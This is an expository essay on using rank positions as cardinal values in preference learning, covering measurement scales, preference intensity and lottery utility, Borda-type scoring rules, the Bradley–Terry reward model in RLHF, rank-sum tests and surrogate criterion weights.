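# Treating rank position as cardinal value in preference learning

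## Orders, scales and preference data

Preference learning uses people's choices, rankings and ratings to estimate what they want. Much of this data is ordinal, meaning that it shows which option a person prefers but not by how much. For example, a voter ranks candidates, a survey respondent puts five policies in order, or an annotator marks the better of two answers from an AI model. People often use such data in ways that require cardinal values, such as adding up support for an option across voters or training a model to produce more of what people prefer. Cardinal values are numbers whose differences are meaningful, so that a gap of 2 is twice a gap of 1. A common way to get them is to assign numbers by rank, from high for first place to low for last.

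### Which numbers one may average

Psychologists ran into the problem with such numbers early. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured, and its members could not even agree on what measurement is. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) proposed classifying scales by how their numbers can be transformed without making the scale less useful.

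An ordinal scale keeps all its information under any increasing function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of the Mohs scale, which ranks mineral hardness from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest). A geologist could square the ten numbers and lose nothing, since only their order has empirical content. An interval scale allows only positive linear functions, ax + b with a above zero. The conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, which multiplies by 9/5 and adds 32, is one such function. It keeps equal temperature gaps equal but changes ratios, so 60 °C looks like twice 30 °C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 140 and 86. On a ratio scale, such as length or temperature in kelvins, zero is not set by convention, and the scale allows only multiplication by a positive number, as in converting inches to centimetres.

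The mean becomes meaningful at the interval scale. On a hardness scale from 1 to 10, a stone of hardness 1 and a stone of hardness 10 have a mean of 5.5, which is higher than the mean of two stones of hardness 5. If the scale is renumbered so that 5 becomes 8 and the grades from 6 to 9 fall between 8 and 10, every mineral keeps its place in the order, but the two middling stones now have the higher mean, 8 against 5.5. A positive linear change, which turns each value x into ax + b with a greater than 0, cannot reverse the comparison because it also turns each mean m into am + b. The median requires only an order, since the middle item stays in the middle under any increasing function.

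Stevens accepted that averages of ordinal data had often led to fruitful results and did not want to ban them, but he warned that they are in error to the extent that the steps of the scale are unequal in size. An average of ranks is therefore only as accurate as its assumption about spacing. Stevens pointed out that even the rank-order correlation coefficient, which is commonly treated as an ordinal statistic, assumes equal intervals between successive ranks. *On measurement scales neither ordinal nor interval* observes that researchers in psychology, economics and medicine routinely average ordinal scales anyway, over the protests of methodologists.

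### One set of rankings, two sets of utilities

A small example shows how much can depend on the spacing. Of the annotators ranking three responses, 60% put A over B over C, and 40% put B over C over A. The table gives two sets of utilities that fit these rankings. Utility means how much an annotator values a response, in units that we assume for now are the same for everybody.

| Group | Order | Utilities in case I | Utilities in case II |
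|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | A, B, C | A 10, B 1, C 0 | A 10, B 9, C 0 |
| 40% | B, C, A | B 10, C 9, A 8 | B 10, C 1, A 0 |
| Average | | A 9.2, B 4.6, C 3.6 | A 6, B 9.4, C 0.4 |

In case I, the majority cares strongly about getting A and is nearly indifferent between B and C, while the minority would be content with any response. In case II, the majority would hardly mind getting B instead of A, and the minority gets no utility from A. A has the highest average utility in case I and B has the highest in case II, but the rankings are identical in both cases. A method that takes only rankings as input must therefore give the same answer in both. If that answer is a single response, it will be wrong in at least one case. Choosing A loses 3.4 points of average utility in case II, and choosing B loses 4.6 in case I.

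Majority voting does not distinguish the cases. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Some electorates have none because their majority preferences form a cycle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains. Here, A is the Condorcet winner, beating both B and C by 60 to 40 whichever set of utilities is true.

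### Intensity, lotteries and comparison between people

The two cases differ in preference intensity, which is how much more a person values one option than another. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, give the example of someone who prefers hot chocolate to coffee more intensely than they prefer tea to herbal tea. This example compares the sizes of two gaps, information that no ranking of the four drinks contains.

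Economists learned to do without statements about intensity of preference in the first half of the twentieth century, when they found that an order of preference was enough to derive the theory of consumer demand. Baccelli and Mongin divide the resulting doctrine, ordinalism, into three tenets: utility functions only represent preferences, preferences only put options in order, and choices only inform an observer about that order. One can accept some of these tenets without the others. Commenting in 1935 on an attempt to bring intensity back, Allen accepted that one might assume people can order increments of preference, but held that only introspection or questioning, not acts of choice, could support the assumption. Similarly, Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that one can test someone's claim to prefer x to y by offering both and watching what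 they choose, but that no known experiment of this kind verifies a claim about intensity.

The apparent exception is choice among lotteries. Take an annotator from the majority and offer B for certain, or else a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Set the utility of A at 10 and that of C at 0. If the annotator is indifferent when p is 0.1, the utility of B is 1, as in case I; if only a 90% chance of A will do, it is 9, as in case II. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that when a person's preferences among lotteries satisfy certain axioms, some utility function u exists such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. Within that format u is unique up to a positive linear function, which makes it an interval scale. Differences follow by algebra. Someone who prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of y or x must have

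½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(y) + ½u(x), and therefore u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z).

This comparison of gaps comes from choices alone, and welfare economists have disagreed for half a century about whether the gaps are gaps in preference. Dietrich (2025), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, lists John Harsanyi and John Broome among those who identify lottery utility with a person's welfare, or at least doubt that the two differ, and Amartya Sen and John Weymark among those who keep them apart. Dietrich sides with Sen and Weymark, arguing that lottery utility combines how good the outcomes are for someone with how that person feels about risk. The same utility curve can describe a person who turns down fair bets because they get less and less out of each extra dollar, or one who values every dollar alike but dislikes gambling. Dietrich also shows that, for well-behaved welfare functions, welfare and lottery utility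 coincide only if the person is neutral to risk in welfare, so that a gamble is as good as a sure outcome with the same expected welfare.

Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, reach a similar separation within expected utility theory. They write utility as u = g(f(x)), where f is the value of an outcome under certainty and g is the attitude to pure risk. Their assumptions imply that g is either linear or exponential, with the exponential form (1 − exp(−αv))/α for an outcome of value v. They have money in mind, but the arithmetic also works for A, B and C. Suppose that a majority annotator values the three at 10, 5 and 0. With α at about 0.44, a marked dislike of risk, this annotator gives up a certain B only for at least a 90% chance of A and otherwise C. With α at about −0.44, a taste for risk, a 10% chance of A is enough. The lotteries would therefore yield the majority's utilities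 in case II or case I, respectively, from the same intensities. There is also some field evidence that risk attitude and strength of preference differ in practice. *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference*, a study of 253 farmers over two consecutive years, found them to be distinct constructs. Lottery utilities are cardinal, but using them as intensities requires a further premise about risk. It is not obvious why risk should matter in an election or a choice between two chatbot answers, where nobody is gambling.

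Suppose, though, that someone did know every person's intensities. Adding them up would still take a common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a classification by Sen in which each class states how far one may alter a profile of utilities without losing information. If utilities are cardinal but not comparable between people, each person's function may undergo its own linear change, with its own multiplier. Multiply the minority's utilities in case I by ten and the averages become A 38, B 40.6 and C 36, so that B overtakes A, though nobody's preferences, intensities or lottery choices have changed. Only if the multiplier has to be the same for everybody does the sum of utilities order the options consistently. (The constants b may still differ from person to person, since they shift all options alike.)

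One remedy is to give everyone the same range, say 0 for the worst option and 10 for the best. In case I, this turns the minority's 8, 9 and 10 into 0, 5 and 10, and A's average lead over B shrinks from 4.6 to 1.4. The numbers are now comparable, but only by stipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether it is fair to count a modest person's contentment with cheap food as equal to that of someone whom only caviar satisfies. In the example, the rescaling gives full weight to people who would have been nearly as happy with any of the three responses.

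### From comparisons to a trained model

AI developers face all of this when they train language models on human judgments, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe its standard form in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. Sometimes they rank a longer list, and the developer breaks it into pairs, so A over B over C becomes A over B, A over C and B over C. The pair A and C, two places apart in the list, then counts as much as a pair of neighbours.

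Next the developer fits a reward model, which gives each response to a prompt a single score r. The usual link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers response y to response y′ is the logistic function of the difference in scores:

P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable. This is equivalent to minimising the sum of log(1 + exp(−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)))) over all comparisons, where y⁺ is the response the annotator preferred and y⁻ is the other. The inverse of the probability formula converts a share of votes into a difference in scores. If A and B were the only responses, a 60–40 split would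 put A ahead by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in both case I and case II.

The distance comes from how often comparisons disagree, which can happen for two reasons. First, a single person may waver between options that are close in value. If people choose more consistently when the utility gap is larger, then, as Baccelli and Mongin explain, the frequencies of their choices measure utility differences. One can model the choice probability as a logistic function of η times the gap, where η is how sharply comparisons follow utility differences. With η at 1, a majority annotator in case I would choose A over B almost always, but B over C, where the gap is 1, only 73% of the time, so the data would retain some information about intensity. Second, different people may rank the options differently. In the example, every annotator always follows their own ranking, so the 60% reflects only how many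 people hold a preference, not how strongly they hold it. The formula treats both situations the same way. As Halpern and colleagues put it, the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth.

Last, the developer trains the policy, which is the AI model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The aim is a high average reward, less a penalty for departing from the base policy, the model before preference training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. At the exact optimum the probability of each response is proportional to

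π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀ is the base policy. Adding a constant to every reward makes no difference here. Stretching some gaps and shrinking others does, even if the order stays the same, so the policy depends on rewards as amounts. And a small β magnifies them. Suppose again that A and B are the only responses and that the base policy gives them equal chances. With β at 0.1, the gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of A by about 58, and the trained policy returns A 98% of the time. In case I that is what one would want. In case II the annotators would have been better off with B, by 3.4 points on average.

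Elections have used a similar conversion from ranks to points since the eighteenth century. The Borda count gives an option one point for each option that a voter ranks below it. Halpern and colleagues reproduce a proof that an idealised reward model puts responses in the same order as their Borda scores. We can therefore ask of both the voting rule and the reward model what people assume when they use a position in an order as an amount.

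## How positions become points

A scoring rule attaches a fixed number of points to each place in a ranking. Each option collects the points for the places it holds on the voters' ballots, and the totals put the options in a collective order. Llamazares (2024), in *Ranking voting systems and surrogate weights*, writes the total of option i as

Z_i = v_i1 · w_1 + v_i2 · w_2 + … + v_im · w_m,

where v_ij is the number of voters who put option i in place j, and w_j is the number of points for that place. The voters supply the v's. The w's come from whoever designs the rule, and the only usual restriction is that a higher place never earns less than a lower one.

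Plurality gives 1 point for first place and nothing for the rest. With m options, the Borda count gives m − 1 points for first place, m − 2 for second and so on down to 0. The Dowdall rule gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Desmond Dowdall devised it in 1971 while he was Nauru's secretary for justice, and Nauru uses it to elect its parliament. Some scoring systems follow no formula. In the Eurovision Song Contest, first place earns 12 points, second 10 and third 8, after which the points fall by one per place.

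Different lists of points can define the same rule. If every voter ranks every option, adding a constant to each place's points or multiplying them all by a positive number leaves the order of the totals unchanged, just as it does for means on an interval scale. The only feature of the list that affects this order is the relative size of the gaps between neighbouring places. Jean-Charles de Borda gave 1 point for last place in his 1784 paper and noted that the choice made no difference.

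### The value of second place

Three options have two gaps between them, so there is only one ratio to choose. We can give first place 1 point, last place 0 and second place s, where s is between 0 and 1. In the running example (60% A, B, C and 40% B, C, A), A earns an average of 0.6 points per annotator, B earns 0.4 + 0.6s and C earns 0.4s. B always beats C, and it beats A when 0.4 + 0.6s > 0.6, or s > 1/3.

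| Rule | Points | s | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | A |
| Dowdall | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.10 | A |
| Borda | 2, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 | B |
| One point for all but last place | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 | B |

(For Dowdall, subtract 1/3 from each place and divide by 2/3.) The ballots are the same in every row.

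Suppose we rescale each annotator's utilities to run from 0 to 1. The minority gives B a 1 and A a 0, so which of the two has the higher average depends on where the majority places B between C at 0 and A at 1. B has the higher average if the majority places it above the threshold of a third. The majority places B at 0.1 in case I of the previous section and at 0.9 in case II. Plurality and Dowdall therefore pick the better response in case I and the worse one in case II, while Borda does the reverse.

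Nitzan and Nitzan explain in *Balancing Democracy* that a scoring rule assumes utilities are cardinal, comparable between people, dependent on rank alone and identical for everyone. One of their examples has three voters and four options. Two voters rank option P third and Q last, and the third voter ranks Q first and P last. A majority prefers P to Q, but Q beats P under Borda by 3 points to 2, because the third voter ranks Q three places above P while the other two each rank P one place above Q. The rule counts the third voter's preference as three times as intense as each of the others', although that voter may care very little about any of the four options.

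Nitzan and Nitzan use such scores to measure the losses majority rule causes. When majority rule and Borda rank a pair differently, they divide the Borda lead of the minority's option by that option's total, which here gives (3 − 2)/3, or a third. Using this measure and a similar one for the majority's losses, they conclude that majority rule is superior to Borda. But dividing by the total makes the result depend on the constant that was supposed not to matter. With Borda's original points, where last place earns 1, the totals are 6 and 5 and the measured loss falls to a sixth.

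Some methods use the ballots themselves to set the spacing between points. In 1990, Wade Cook and Moshe Kress proposed scoring each candidate with whichever permitted list of points suits that candidate best, but this often leaves several candidates with the maximum score. Later models look for a single list for everybody. Foroughi and Aouni's model picks the list that makes the highest total as low as possible, provided that first place is worth at least twice second place, and second place at least one and a half times third. Llamazares gives an example with 30 voters who each rank three of six candidates, in which two lists are equally good by this standard, so someone would still have to choose between them. Points in the ratio 2 : 1 : 0 put the leading candidate in a tie with one rival, while 6 : 3 : 2 puts the same candidate in a tie with a different rival, who came third under the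 other list.

### The Borda count as a count of wins

The Borda count's other form, one point for each option ranked below, seems to involve no choice of spacing. If a voter ranks m options without ties, the option in place r has m − r options below it. Its Borda points on that ballot are also m − r. So each point stands for one option beaten on one ballot, and adding over voters gives

Borda total of x = sum over every other option y of N(x, y),

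where N(x, y) is the number of voters who rank x above y. There are m − 1 opponents and n voters, so dividing by n(m − 1) gives the average share of voters who prefer x to another option. This is the rescaled Borda score, and it is a win rate. In the example, A beats both B and C with 60% of the annotators and scores 0.6. B beats A with 40% and C with 100%, for an average of 0.7. C gets 40% against A and nothing against B, which makes 0.2. The scores match the Borda row of the table.

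Equal spacing is the only spacing that can be worked out from the pairwise counts alone. If one voter ranks three options in some order and another ranks them in reverse, every pair is tied at one vote each. With 1 point for first place, s for second and 0 for third, the two options at the ends each earn 1 point in total and the middle one earns 2s, so all three tie only if s is 1/2. More generally, Borda is the only scoring rule under which all options tie whenever every pair does, a theorem given in Terzopoulou (2023) and proved by Peyton Young in 1974 and by Bengt Hansson and Henrik Sahlquist in 1976.

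Each pairwise comparison is ordinal, since it records only which option is higher. Averaging the comparisons adds an assumption about spacing, because a win over one opponent counts as much as a win over any other. B's 0.7 includes a full win over C, which nobody ranks first, even though the majority in case I hardly prefers B to C.

The two forms agree only when rankings are complete and strict. If an annotator cannot separate A and B but puts both above C, counting a tie as half a win gives A and B 1.5 points each. Under a rule based on place, they could both be first, with 2 points each, or both second, with 1. There are more possibilities when voters rank only their top options. If a voter names one favourite out of five, counting ties as half-wins gives the favourite 4 points for beating the others, which get 1.5 each for tying among themselves. Another convention gives those four nothing,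 and yet another gives the favourite only 1 point because the ballot has only one name on it. Several extensions had been proposed for particular uses before Terzopoulou and Endriss asked, in *The Borda Class*, which one is right.

Even the constant matters on such ballots. Llamazares reproduces an example by Cook and Kress in which 20 voters each rank four of six candidates. The table shows how many voters put each of the three strongest candidates in each place, and the candidates' totals under three lists of points. An unranked candidate gets no points.

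| Candidate | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 43 | 27 | 8.67 |
| Y | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 38 | 25 | 8.50 |
| Z | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 40 | 24 | 9.17 |

If every place is worth one point less, Z loses 16 points and Y loses 13, because Z appears on more ballots, so the two swap positions. Z also wins under the Dowdall points. When annotators see only some of the pairs, an option's win rate also depends on which opponents it faces. B's win rate could be anywhere from 40%, if B faces only A, to 100%, if B faces only C.

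### Rank sums in statistical tests

Statisticians also add up ranks, and they can do so without assuming anything about value. Frank Wilcoxon published the best-known test of this kind in 1945, and Henry Mann and Donald Whitney gave an equivalent version in 1947. Suppose three students taught by a new method score 4, 7 and 9 on an exam, and three taught by the old method score 3, 5 and 6. If we rank all six from lowest to highest, the new-method group has ranks 2, 5 and 6, which sum to 13.

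This sum is again a count of wins plus a constant. A student's rank is one more than the number of students below. The new-method students have 0, 1 and 2 members of their own group below them, so 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 points of the rank sum are there regardless of the scores. The remaining 7 points count the pairs in which a new-method student outscored an old-method student, out of nine such pairs. In general, if W is the rank sum of a group of size n, the number of pairwise wins is

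U = W − n(n + 1)/2.

Wilcoxon's test uses the statistic W, and Mann and Whitney's uses U. If the teaching method made no difference, each of the 20 ways of assigning three of the six ranks to the first group would be equally likely. Four of those ways give a sum of 13 or more, so chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable 20% of the time.

The calculation doesn't depend on how much better a 9 is than a 7, so changing the 9 to 900 would give the same answer. We could also replace the ranks with other scores, such as ones with wider gaps at the extremes, and the test would still be valid, because the same shuffling argument gives the chance distribution for any list of scores. The spacing of the scores affects which kinds of difference the test detects most readily, and in an election it can decide who wins.

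Milton Friedman's test of 1937 deals with several judges who rank the same items. With n judges and k items it takes the rank total R of each item, where rank 1 is best, and computes

12/(nk(k + 1)) · (sum of R²) − 3n(k + 1).

If there are 100 annotators in the running example, the rank totals are 180 for A, 160 for B and 260 for C, and the statistic is 56. This is above the usual 5% threshold of 5.99 for three items, so we can conclude that the annotators did not rank the responses at random. Taking B's mean rank of 1.6, against 1.8 for A, as a sign that B is the better response requires the equal-spacing assumption, which the test did not need. This is because a mean rank is m minus the average Borda points.

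### From ranked criteria to weights

In decision analysis, people often rank criteria. A car buyer, for instance, might put safety above fuel economy and fuel economy above luggage space. The standard model rates each option a on each criterion and takes a weighted sum,

V(a) = w_1 · v_1(a) + … + w_N · v_N(a),

where v_i(a) is the option's value on criterion i and the weights w_i add up to 1. Danielson and Ekenberg (2016), in *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM*, observe that most people struggle to state exact weights but can rank the criteria more easily. Analysts then derive "surrogate" weights from the order. The three classic formulas give the following weights to the criterion in place i out of N.

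| Weights | Formula | For four criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Rank sum | 2(N + 1 − i) / (N(N + 1)) | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |
| Reciprocal | (1/i) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) | 0.48, 0.24, 0.16, 0.12 |
| Rank-order centroid | (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/N) / N | 0.52, 0.27, 0.15, 0.06 |

Rank-sum weights are Borda points, with 1 for last place, divided by their total. Reciprocal weights are Dowdall points divided by their total. Centroid weights are the average of the corners of the region containing every set of weights that respects the ranking. With four criteria, this region has four corners: all the weight on the first criterion, half on each of the first two, a third on each of the first three, and a quarter on each. The difference between the centroid weights at ranks i and i + 1 is 1/(N · i), where N is the number of criteria, so with four criteria the first difference is three times as large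 as the last.

When the points are used as weights for criteria, adding or subtracting a constant can change the decision. Subtracting one from each of the weights 4, 3, 2, 1 gives 3, 2, 1, 0, which removes the last criterion from the decision and makes the first worth three times the third instead of twice. Weights need meaningful ratios and differences, but a ranking gives only the order of the criteria.

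In weighted sums, getting the order of the weights right can matter much more than getting their spacing right. Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, report an unpublished simulation by David Seaver with five criteria and 1,000 options. Seaver took weights in the proportions 81, 49, 25, 9 and 1 as the true ones. Weights with equal steps, 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, gave overall values that correlated at 0.97 with the true values. Among the 100 options that no other option matched or beat on every criterion, the correlation was 0.96. For equal weights, the two correlations were 0.75 and 0.51. A high correlation does not guarantee a good choice, though. In another example in the paper, with four cars, equal weights give values that correlate at 0.90 with the buyer's own, but the car with the highest resulting value is worth 17% less to the buyer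 than the best one.

Stillwell and Edwards also re-examined three real applications in which people had stated numerical weights. In a comparison of seven school desegregation plans for Los Angeles, all the rank-based methods correlated at 0.98 or better with the stated weights, and every method picked the same plan. For six hypothetical nuclear waste sites rated on seven criteria, rank-sum weights reached a correlation of 0.99 and came closest to the experts' ordering of the sites, while reciprocal weights ordered them less accurately than equal weights did. The experts had given their top two criteria nearly equal weights, 0.27 and 0.25, but the reciprocal formula gave them 0.39 and 0.19. For 31 cars rated on eleven criteria, reciprocal weights did best, with a correlation of 0.93 against 0.80 for rank-sum weights. Which formula did better depended on how closely it matched the weights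 people already had.

Simulation seemed to offer a more general answer. The method that became standard, which Danielson and Ekenberg credit to Barron and Barrett, starts by drawing a random set of "true" weights. The program keeps only their order, and each formula turns that order into surrogate weights. The program then draws random values for the options on each criterion and checks whether the surrogate weights select the same option as the true weights. A formula is judged by its hit rate, the share of many such rounds in which the two selections match. In *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* (1996), Barron and Barrett found that all three formulas did surprisingly well and that centroid weights were the most accurate. In the original comparison, reciprocal weights came second, slightly ahead of rank-sum weights.

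The result depends on how the program draws the true weights. Barron and Barrett's design in effect divides a fixed total at random among the criteria, with every division equally likely. When such weights are sorted, their average is exactly the centroid, so the design favours the centroid formula. Roberts and Goodwin (2002) instead gave the most important criterion 100 points, drew the others independently between 0 and 100, and rescaled. Danielson and Ekenberg report that rank-sum weights came first under this design and centroid weights second. Sorted independent draws from a uniform range are evenly spaced on average, which favours the equal steps of rank-sum weights.

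In *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems*, Lakmayer and Danielson (2025) ran both kinds of draw, with a million simulated decisions for each setting. They found the following hit rates, in per cent.

| Criteria and options | Fixed total: centroid | Fixed total: rank sum | Independent draws: centroid | Independent draws: rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 90.3 | 88.3 | 87.3 | 89.3 |
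| 6 and 6 | 84.8 | 79.8 | 79.9 | 87.2 |
| 9 and 9 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 76.2 | 87.3 |
| 12 and 12 | 83.4 | 73.1 | 73.6 | 87.7 |

The choice of formula hardly matters with three criteria, but with twelve the wrong choice loses 10 to 14 percentage points, and the ranking alone is not enough to identify which choice is wrong. *A note on using centroid weights in additive multi-criteria decision analysis* likewise finds that in the earlier comparisons, the formulas' relative performance depends entirely on how one defines the set of true weights. A compromise formula that adds reciprocal and rank-sum weights before rescaling is less sensitive to that definition. With nine criteria, it scored 81.3% with a fixed total and 83.0% with independent draws.

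Weights that people have stated are a better test than either kind of draw. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compared eight methods with a large sample of stated weights. The compromise formula came closest on average. Weights that shrink by a constant factor, each 0.716 times the one before, did just as well on three of the four measures. Rank-sum weights were generally next best, while centroid weights, which did best in many simulations, did relatively poorly. This is some evidence that equal steps are a tolerable guess about how people weigh criteria, and that slightly steeper weights are a better one. The comparison measured how close the formulas came to stated weights, not how often they lead to the right decision.

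These formulas can also be improved by asking people how much more important each criterion is than the next. Danielson and Ekenberg simulated decision-makers who could mark each criterion as slightly, clearly or much more important than the next. Adapting the compromise formula to use these answers raised its average hit rate from 82.8% to 86.9%.

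## Arguments for equal steps between ranks

In the running example, a scoring rule selects B if it scores second place more than a third of the way from last place to first. The Borda count puts it halfway. People have defended this equal spacing since the eighteenth century. Some estimate how much a voter values each option, and others derive equal steps from conditions that a good voting rule should meet.

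### Borda's appeal to ignorance

Jean-Charles de Borda first presented his method to the French Academy of Sciences in 1770. His *On elections by ballot* gives an example with 21 voters and three candidates.

| Voters | Order |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 7 | A, C, B |
| 7 | B, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, A |

A has the most first places, although 13 of the 21 voters put A last. If first, second and third place earn 3, 2 and 1 points, the totals are 37 for A, 42 for B and 47 for C, which is the reverse of their order by first places.

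Borda justifies these points by considering a voter who ranks three candidates A, B, C. B's merit to this voter could lie anywhere between the merits of A and C. Borda argues that because we have no reason to think it lies nearer to one than the other, A's lead over B must count the same as B's lead over C. He applies the same reasoning to four or more candidates. He also assumes that voters are equal, and infers that a given place is worth the same on every ballot.

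The example gives Borda's order even without equal steps. If first place is worth 1 point, second place s and last place 0, A gets 8 points, B gets 7 + 7s and C gets 6 + 14s. At s = 1/7, all three have 8 points. Any higher value gives Borda's order, and any lower value gives the plurality order. So the example is a good reason to give second place some points, but the Dowdall rule, where s = 1/4, also gives Borda's order.

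The argument from ignorance is also weaker than it looks, because having no reason to think one step larger doesn't give us a reason to think the steps equal. The best guess for B's merit depends on the scale we use to express our uncertainty, so Borda could not defend the midpoint just by calling it the best guess. Suppose a ballot ranks B between A, with a merit of 100, and C, with a merit of 0. If every merit in between is equally likely for B, B's average is 50. If every square root of merit between 0 and 10 is equally likely, which is just as consistent with the ballot, the average is 33. Borda's contemporary Condorcet seems to have been criticizing this part of the argument when he commented on the points in 1785, according to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA).

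The second premise has a similar problem. We can give all voters the same points to award without believing they have the same amount at stake. In case II, a majority annotator gains 1 unit of utility from getting A instead of B, and a minority annotator loses 10. Under Borda's points, these differences are 1 and 2.

### Laplace's urns

Pierre-Simon Laplace turned the argument into a calculation in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. He imagines that each voter has an urn with an unlimited supply of balls and gives each candidate a number of balls proportional to the candidate's merit. The ballot records only the order of these numbers. Laplace fixes the number for the top candidate, treats all combinations of smaller numbers that fit the ranking as equally likely, and averages the number for each rank. If the first of four candidates gets 100 balls, the others get about 75, 50 and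 25 on average, so the points are in the ratio 4 : 3 : 2 : 1.

The modern version treats a voter's values for the options as independent random draws from a uniform distribution, in which every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Four draws cut this interval into five pieces. Five random points on a circle of circumference 1 also make five arcs, which by symmetry have the same average length. Cutting the circle at one of the points gives an interval with four random points in it, so each piece has an average length of 1/5. The four values, sorted from the top, therefore average 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

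Other distributions give different gaps. An exponential distribution has many low values and a few very high ones. We can think of four draws from it as the lifetimes of four light bulbs, where every bulb still burning is equally likely to fail in the next hour, whatever its age. If a bulb lasts 1 unit of time on average, the first of the four fails after 1/4 on average, the second 1/3 later, the third another 1/2 later, and the last another 1 later. The average gaps between lifetimes, from longest to shortest, are therefore 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Four draws from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve), ranked from highest to lowest, average 1.03, 0.30, −0.30 and −1.03.

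| Distribution | Average gaps, from the top | Points, with first place at 1 and last at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 |
| Exponential | 1, 0.50, 0.33 | 1, 0.45, 0.18, 0 |
| Normal | 0.73, 0.59, 0.73 | 1, 0.64, 0.36, 0 |

In general, if F(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x, the average gap between places r and r + 1 among m options is

m! / (r! (m − r)!) · ∫ (1 − F(x))^r · F(x)^(m − r) dx.

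For each x, the formula gives the probability that exactly r of the m values lie above x, and the integral adds up these probabilities. Gaps are wide where draws are sparse, at the top of an exponential distribution and at both ends of a normal one. A uniform distribution has no sparse region, so its ranks are evenly spaced. The voters' rankings are the same in every row of the table, so the spacing comes entirely from the assumed distribution.

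Laplace himself did not think that equal steps were always right. One candidate's merit does not exclude another's, but when an assembly chooses among contradictory propositions, only one can be true, so each voter has a fixed total of probability to divide among them. If all divisions that follow the voter's ranking are equally likely, the average shares of four propositions, from last to first, are proportional to 1/4, 1/4 + 1/3, 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2, and 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1, or 3, 7, 13 and 25 in whole numbers. The gaps match those of the exponential distribution, and dividing the numbers by their total gives the centroid weights of decision analysis. Borda, by contrast, held that his rules applied equally to deliberations among different opinions.

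With three propositions, Laplace's points are in the ratio 11 : 5 : 2. If A, B and C in the running example were propositions, A would average 0.6 · 11 + 0.4 · 2 = 7.4 points and B would average 0.4 · 11 + 0.6 · 5 = 7.4. A and B would tie, whereas B wins when they are candidates.

Laplace's calculation also requires voters to rank in good faith, and he did not expect them to. He observed that people rank their favourite's most dangerous rival last, which helps mediocre candidates, and that societies that tried the method gave it up. In the running example, the majority could make A win by ranking the candidates A, C, B. A would then score 0.6, C 0.5 and B 0.4, and we could not infer from C's second place how much anyone values it.

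### Paying each rank its expected utility

Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011), in *On the Justice of Decision Rules*, prove a general version of Laplace's result. They assume that utilities are comparable between people, and that each person's utility for each option is an independent draw from one distribution. Under these assumptions, the rule with the highest expected average utility, among all rules that take only rankings as input, is always a scoring rule. It gives each place points equal to the expected utility of the option in that place.

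The proof is short. Take the rankings as given and pick an option x. Its expected average utility is the average of what we expect each person to get from it. Since the draws are independent, one person's ranking is no help in predicting another person's utility. And since all options have the same distribution, the only useful fact about x in a person's ranking is its place. So the expected average utility of x is

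(n_1 · e_1 + n_2 · e_2 + … + n_m · e_m) / n,

where n is the number of people, n_r is the number who put x in place r, and e_r is the expected value of the r-th highest of m draws. This is the total of a scoring rule with points e_1 to e_m, divided by n.

The Borda count is the best rule for some distributions but not for others. It is best for uniform draws, and Robert Weber had already shown in 1978 that it is the best scoring rule for large populations in that case. With three options it is also best for every symmetric distribution, because the middle one of three draws then lies halfway between the others on average. With more options and a normal distribution, the rule should separate the best options from each other, and the worst from each other, more sharply than those in the middle. The Cauchy distribution, a bell curve with much heavier tails, makes this pattern so extreme that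 the best rule barely distinguishes the options between first and last place. For exponential draws and three options, second place should be worth a third of first place, the value at which A and B tie in the running example.

Apesteguia and colleagues also simulated groups of 2 to 100 people choosing among three to seven options, and judged each rule by how often it picked the option with the highest average utility. The rule given by the theorem did best for all three distributions tested (uniform, normal and exponential).

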